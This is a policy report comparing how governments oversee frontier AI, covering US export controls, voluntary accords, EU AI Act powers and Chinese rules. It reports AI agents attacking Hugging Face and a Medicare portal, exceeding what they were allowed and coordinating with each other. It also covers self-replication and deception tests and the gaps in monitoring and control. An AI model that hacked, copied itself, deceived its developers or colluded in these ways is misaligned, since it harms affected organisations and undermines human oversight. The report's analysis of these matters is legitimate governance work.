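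The power also has no published threshold, so developers cannot tell in advance what would trigger it, and other governments cannot count on it. AISI and the US government both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, but Commerce then acted on a report from a private company. This suggests that the testers and the officials who used the power were not working from a common standard. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

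### A framework that only participants may read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing arrangements. A White House official said they had met the deadline, and on 4 August the administration went over the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. It did not plan to publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

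There are decent reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published hacking test shows attackers what to practise, and developers can train their models to pass it. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who must be told what, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

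The framework also exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The exemption is awkward because open-weight releases are the hardest to undo, since no company can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 in an evening.

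### The "morally binding" accord

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump invited the heads of the main AI companies to the White House on 29 September. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short accord with him. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

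The accord's text addresses takeover more directly than the June order does. It names alignment and applies from training onward, so it would have covered OpenAI's research models in May. Its weakness is enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism to uphold it. Each company picks its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's board. No public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a sanction, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The text says laws might eventually follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

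In early October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It began a 120-day study and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reporting had been poor. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

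In December the six companies (SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which it owns) agreed to deadlines for their promises. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first meeting of the board committee. The deadlines remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

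### What federal law can already reach

A company's public promise can indirectly have some legal force in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that announced an outside audit and never held one might well be deceiving its customers. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

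A subpoena is compulsory, so it may get investigators documents that AISI could only request. But the FTC investigates after the event, and its usual remedy for a first offence is an order to change a practice, with fines if the company breaks the order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so he is negotiating voluntary commitments with the companies while investigating two of them.

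Congress could replace all this with a statute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argued that the bill is so broad that it would cover existing systems. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The larger bill has little chance of passing soon. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and Duball described Congress in September as at an impasse.

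### California and New York

The clearest legal duties on American frontier developers come from two states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

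Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would not count as loss of control. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the required sense is debatable, and a company's lawyers could argue that it did not have to report such an attack to the state.

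New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fines of this size are tiny for the companies concerned. Basu reports, for example, that OpenAI was trying to raise money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

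The federal government may also override both laws. A bipartisan draft bill that circulated in June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress has not yet agreed on such a bill. Companies also face pressure from private lawsuits, including a class action in California against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit is based on the state's older law against hacking, and the plaintiffs argue that a company cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

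### The two countries compared

| | United Kingdom | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | By agreement with each company | By agreement, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
| Publication | AISI publishes some of its results | Classified hacking tests and an unpublished framework | Developers must publish safety plans and model reports |
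| Power to delay a release | None specific to AI | None specific to AI, but export controls worked in June 2026 | None |
| Penalties | None specific to AI | None for breaking the accord; the FTC may act on deception | Up to $1 million per violation |

Britain tests AI models more openly than the United States does, but has less power over the companies that make them. Much of what outsiders know about the abilities of frontier models comes from AISI's published results, yet any company can stop cooperating without penalty. The United States has the companies, the computers and some powerful general laws, but the federal government has moved its own testing out of public view. Other countries therefore depend on American decisions that they can neither inspect nor predict.

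Neither government has a right to enter a company and inspect a model in training. If another group of agents set up a message board inside an American developer, British officials would probably learn of it from the company or the press. U.S. federal officials have told companies to report such incidents, and California law might require the company to report it to the state within 15 days.

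## How do the EU and other advanced economies oversee frontier AI?

The European Union can legally compel AI developers to cooperate, while Britain and the United States mostly have to ask. Since August 2026, EU officials have been able to order a developer to hand over documents or give them access to a model, and to fine it for refusing. South Korea also has a binding law, but with a higher threshold and very small fines. Japan relies on cooperation, and Canada, Singapore, Australia and India have institutes that study AI but have no power over developers.

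### Which models the EU law covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI according to how it is used, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than a spam filter. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Guidance from the European Commission (2024), the EU's executive, lists "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" among these risks.

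Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. It can designate a smaller model that is just as capable, and can change the threshold as technology develops. Under Article 52, a developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but the model keeps its classification unless the Commission agrees.

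Crossing the threshold brings duties, but the Act does not limit how large a model anyone may train. The rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

Article 55 gives these developers four duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders. Developers of every general-purpose model also have lighter duties, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

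### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed than Article 55, which does not specify how to test a model or how much risk is too much. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

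The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists possible sources, among them deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking, and AI that improves other AI. These are the abilities and tendencies that researchers worry about in a takeover, and few other official documents are this specific about what companies should look for.

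A signatory first writes a plan that divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It works out how its model could cause harm, tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and decides which tier the model has reached. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning around the time of release. Outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

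The Code's main weakness is that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can dispute a company's choice, but no official threshold defines when the risk of losing control is too high. Two signatories could therefore reach different decisions from the same test results while both following the Code.

The Code's rules on incidents are firmer. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. California's definition of a reportable loss of control is narrower. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act.

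### What the AI Office can now do

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office usually begins with a request for information. If the answers are not good enough, it can examine the model itself and may appoint outside experts to help. Draft procedural rules would let it inspect source code, model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

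The Commission can "ask" companies to act under the law, and can fine those that refuse. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

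This is not a licensing system. Developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market, according to a European Commission (2026) announcement about AI and cybersecurity. They do these evaluations themselves and do not have to submit models to the AI Office for approval.

The Office also has few people working on AI safety, only 40 of its 140 staff, according to the news agency Agence Europe. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 outside experts can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves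 itself. The Commission also plans a new EU capacity for evaluating models, which it expects to be working in 2027.

### What the amending law changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies had complained that they could not prepare for some of the Act's rules because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July.

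The main change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or education, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. These rules concern how organisations use AI and have little to do with a frontier model escaping its developer's control. The powers over general-purpose models still started on time.

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in one respect. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. Without the change, the Office might have supervised the model while national authorities supervised the agent, even though a dangerous failure could easily involve both.

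### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

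In September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests about their agents' break-ins. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to press reports summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

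In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the AI Office had not publicly fined a frontier developer or forced one to change a model.

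A formal case would depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. OpenAI's agents seem to fit that description, and lawyers quoted in the press doubt that the Act applies.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Its guidelines also treat a model's main training run and whatever the developer later builds on it as a single model, so a research version of a model already on sale might fall under the Act. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

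The exemption looks strong for a model unconnected to anything on sale, but much weaker for a test of a product that customers already use. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably also point out that the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. If the companies win on the research exemption, the EU will have strong powers over released models but almost none over those that developers keep to themselves, which are often their most capable.

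Even where the Act clearly applies, the Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results for itself.

### South Korea's binding law

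South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, with support for data centres, training and small companies. Its safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (ten times the EU figure), use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said that no existing model met all these conditions.

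A developer that meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry.

The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a company neglected its safety duties, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem or stop, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so no company faces one before late January 2027. A fine that small would hardly affect a frontier developer, so the order, the bad publicity and the risk of losing Korean customers matter more.

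South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. Its stated purposes include dealing with technical failures, misuse and the loss of human control over AI. The safety institute does research and testing, while the ministry holds the legal powers.

### Japan's cooperative approach

Japan passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law set up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the law has no compute threshold or penalties. The government can look into harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance.

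In an early case in January 2026, Japan's government asked X, the social network where xAI's chatbot Grok runs, to improve its safeguards after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. Ministers hinted at legal measures if X did nothing. Such pressure can work on a company that values its standing in Japan, and it is much quicker than a court case. It is less reliable against a company that thinks it is in a race and has few Japanese customers to lose.

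Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government agency that promotes information technology. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it would double that number and eventually aim for about 200. The institute's best-known work is a guide to evaluating AI safety, whose ten headings include fairness, privacy, security and robustness but not loss of control.

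### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer based outside the EU, South Korea and Japan trains a chatbot model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wants to sell it in all three. The developer uses 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, for a total of 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> per second. At that rate, the model passes the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about two weeks and finishes training after about six.

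In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to Recital 112 of the Act, an explanatory note to the law, developers allocate computing power in advance. This developer knew its computing budget before training began, so its notice could be due before the model passed the threshold. The developer must also appoint a representative in the EU, prepare the documents that every general-purpose model needs, and carry out the four duties in Article 55. If it signs the Code of Practice, it must specifically assess the risk of loss of control.

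The model has used only 30% of the compute that triggers South Korea's safety duties, so its developer does not have to assess the risk of losing control. The developer must still tell users that they are using generative AI and label the model's output. Further duties may apply if someone uses the model for a sensitive purpose such as medical care or hiring.

Japan's law would treat the model like any other. The developer should cooperate with the government and follow its voluntary guidelines. The safety institute could ask to test the model, but the developer could refuse without breaking a rule.

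The same model would therefore be treated as a systemic risk in the EU but as an ordinary product in South Korea and Japan. The developer would probably do one risk assessment, for the EU, and could then share the results with the Korean and Japanese governments, so users in those countries may get some protection from EU law. But if the developer stayed out of the EU market, no authority in the EU, South Korea or Japan could require the assessment.

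### Institutes without powers

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute divides its research between government scientists and CIFAR, a research organisation that gives grants to academics. Two of CIFAR's larger projects concern fake AI-generated evidence in courts and AI systems that treat dialect speakers unfairly, though it also funds work on alignment. A bill that would have regulated powerful AI systems lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

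France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025. The institute began as a partnership of four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, with no separate legal status. Its remit covers systemic risks, particularly to national security, and is broad enough to include loss of control. In 2025, INESIA joined other countries' institutes in a test of AI agents. France has a frontier developer, Mistral, but the EU's AI Office enforces the rules on Mistral's models.

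Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to a research centre that the government had founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. In late 2024 a government agency ran an exercise in which more than 300 people from nine Asian countries tried to draw culturally biased answers from four AI models. The exercise revealed problems that English-only tests could easily miss. Singapore has since paid more attention to keeping AI under control. It hosted the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, and in January 2026 it published voluntary guidance on AI agents, advising organisations to limit what an agent can access and to make specific people responsible for it.

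India runs its safety institute as a network of universities and other partners. The government's AI programme has a budget of more than 100 billion rupees, of which about 205 million, or 0.2%, went to safe and trusted AI. Early projects dealt mainly with deepfakes, bias and privacy. National guidelines from November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but they recommend relying on existing laws for now.

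Australia's institute is the newest of the five. The government announced it in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, and at about the same time dropped a plan for compulsory safeguards on high-risk AI. The institute advises ministers and existing regulators on new risks. An earlier 2025 study by the Gradient Institute, an independent research group, found that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe by itself. Australia's industry department supported the study. Its finding became more pressing a year later, when OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other.

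| | Main body | Legal power over frontier developers | Access to models before release | Attention to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | Can demand information and access, request a recall and fine up to 3% of turnover | No routine access; developers do the testing | The Code names it as a risk that signatories must assess |
| South Korea | Science ministry and AI Safety Institute | Duties from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; fines up to 30 million won, on hold until at least January 2027 | No routine access | Part of the institute's stated purpose |
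| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Guidance only | Voluntary | Not a heading in its main testing guide |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Some grants for alignment research |
| France | INESIA | None of its own; EU law applies | Voluntary | Covered by its work on systemic risks |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Covered by research priorities and guidance on agents |
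| India | AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Listed as a risk in national guidelines |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Not named, but its remit covers emerging risks |

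## How does China govern AI, and what does it propose internationally?

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, and its internet regulator can keep a chatbot from reaching the public. Nearly all of these rules concern what AI systems tell people. The danger of AI escaping human control comes up in voluntary guidance, leaders' speeches and research at state-backed laboratories, but hardly at all in the law.

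### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures on generative AI have required companies to assess the security of any public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this includes almost every chatbot. A company tests its own model first and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials test the model with their own questions before passing the file to Beijing. A service that fails cannot launch. Neither AISI nor the EU's AI Office has a comparable power to approve models before launch.

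Officials judge AI models against a technical standard that has been a national standard since November 2025, though it is formally only a recommendation. It lists 31 risks under five headings: content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its staff try 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. None of the 31 risks is about a model that deceives its developer, copies itself or resists being switched off.

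More recent changes follow the same pattern. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, and online platforms have had to check for these labels. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI companions, which would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine and bring in a person when someone mentions suicide. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to monitoring AI's risks and improving ethical rules, but it doesn't require developers to pass any new test. These rules address real harms, but a developer could follow all of them and still train a system that nobody could control.

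The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. If a Chinese company had been running the research agents that attacked Hugging Face, the Measures would not have required it to file anything. Two other rules might have helped. Ethics rules from 2023 require outside experts to review research on highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake. This is the closest Chinese law comes to checking a dangerous system during development. Since November 2025, most companies have also had to report a serious cybersecurity incident on their networks within four hours, far less time than California allows for AI incidents.

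Gaps in the written law matter less in China than they would in Britain, because Chinese officials can pressure a company without citing a statute. If they told a developer to stop a training run, it would probably comply. But they would first have to know that the run was dangerous, and no law requires the developer to test for that.

China has no general AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as having grown cautious about adding binding rules, and as keeping its influence by regularly updating technical guidance instead. Loss of control appears in that guidance.

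### What the Safety Governance Framework adds

China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In the first version, a year earlier, the committee had warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. In the second, it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap", according to China Daily. In a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), he wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and that humanity's long-term survival was among the things at stake.

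The committee also introduced a way of grading risks, described in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. In principle, this would let officials treat a very capable system more strictly before it had harmed anyone. But the framework has no compute threshold or test score at which stricter treatment begins, and no penalty for a company that ignores it.

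The framework is mostly useful as evidence of what Chinese experts and officials worry about. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing open-source models. The second worry is awkward for Beijing because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and the government promotes this practice abroad. Chinese guidance has often become a standard and then a condition of market access, so the framework may be an early draft of binding rules. More than a year after its release, however, it had not led to binding rules on loss of control.

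### An association in place of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, is China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

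The association mainly represents Chinese experts in discussions with foreign institutes and advises the Chinese government. It has no legal powers, and unlike AISI, it is not a government department with its own large testing staff. Its members do their own tests and publish under their own names. Some members, including the Shanghai laboratory, also build AI models, so they are less independent of developers than a government tester would be.

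A foreign government that wants to discuss loss of control with China can therefore talk to some well-informed people, several of whom advise Chinese leaders. But the CAC and the ministries hold the legal powers, so it is less clear whether anything these people agree to would bind a Chinese company.

### What Chinese tests have found

The best-known Chinese results concern self-replication. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the tools to operate a computer and told them to make a working copy of themselves. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In a March 2025 follow-up, the group found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. They described this as crossing a "red line".

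That description overstates the finding. The models already had their own files and a suitable machine, and nobody was trying to stop them, so they mostly had to copy files and start a program. AISI's self-replication tests also covered the harder parts, such as obtaining a machine to run on. The Fudan work does show that copying is no longer the obstacle to self-replication for an open-weight model.

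In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a broader study with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. They tested leading Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research without human supervision, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, they used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk.

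No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or unsupervised AI research. Most models stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but some of those trained to reason at length crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons.

These reassuring results are more than a year old, and AI agents have broken into real companies since. The study's design matters more than its results. Its Chinese researchers chose much the same dangers as the EU's Code of Practice and AISI, including deception and self-replication, and proposed lines that a model should not cross. If the two sides ever negotiated a shared limit, they could start from a similar view of the danger. But the laboratory has no power to hold back a model that crosses a line,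 and Chinese law does not require developers to run these tests.

### The plan and the new organisation

China has been more ambitious abroad. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. Much of the Chinese plan concerns computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and help for developing countries. One point, on safety, calls for risk assessment, a widely accepted governance framework and sharing of information about threats, but sets no limit on what anyone may build.

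At the same conference, Li proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He argued that however the technology evolves, "it should be under human control", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create WAICO, with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India did not join. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at a ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

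WAICO had 37 members and had not yet settled its leadership, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. The member countries have about 40% of the world's population, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC cites. China accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

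WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, which makes it more formal than anything the AI safety summits have produced. But its three priorities, as SESEC lists them, are building members' AI skills, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's role. None of these restricts what a member may build, so inspectors would have nothing to check and other members would have nothing to punish. Coverage is also a problem, because China is the only member with developers near the frontier. The United States, which is not a member, has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

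### What APEC agreed under Chinese chairmanship

China also chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2026. APEC's 21 member economies include the United States, so an agreement there would have covered most of the leading AI developers. But APEC works by consensus, and its statements are not binding.

APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their statement (APEC, 2026) listed data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse as the risks of AI, but did not mention systems acting against their developers' wishes. A forum hosted by the CAC the next day produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which encourages secure development, wider adoption and open-source models with strong security. Participants thought the next challenge was to put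 models to use rather than to build more powerful ones, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026).

Before APEC leaders met in Shenzhen in November, China proposed another text that called for "safe and trusted" AI development alongside wider use of AI in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* that the Chinese official chairing the preparatory talks announced an "important consensus" on AI but gave no details.

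The leaders then adopted a statement on technology and jobs, which promotes "digital and emerging technologies" for employment, training and public services and mentions AI by name only in the title of an earlier initiative (APEC, 2026). If this statement grew out of China's proposal, negotiators dropped the language about safety. The innovation section of the leaders' main declaration is similar, repeating the July list of breaches, scams and misuse (APEC, 2026).

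### Sincere concern or a bid for influence?

China's proposals could come from a real wish to keep AI under human control, a wish for influence and technology, or both. There is decent evidence for each motive.

China's domestic policy suggests that its concern about losing control of AI is sincere. Its technical guidance for Chinese companies, written in Chinese, covers loss of control, which a state trying only to impress foreigners would have little reason to include. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The government had already added AI to the hazards in its national emergency plan. The party also has a selfish reason for concern, since it tolerates no rival centre of power and would be unlikely to welcome an AI system that answered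 to nobody. At the 2026 Shanghai conference Xi promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This promise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese officials also use "controllable" for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers and for content that the state can manage.

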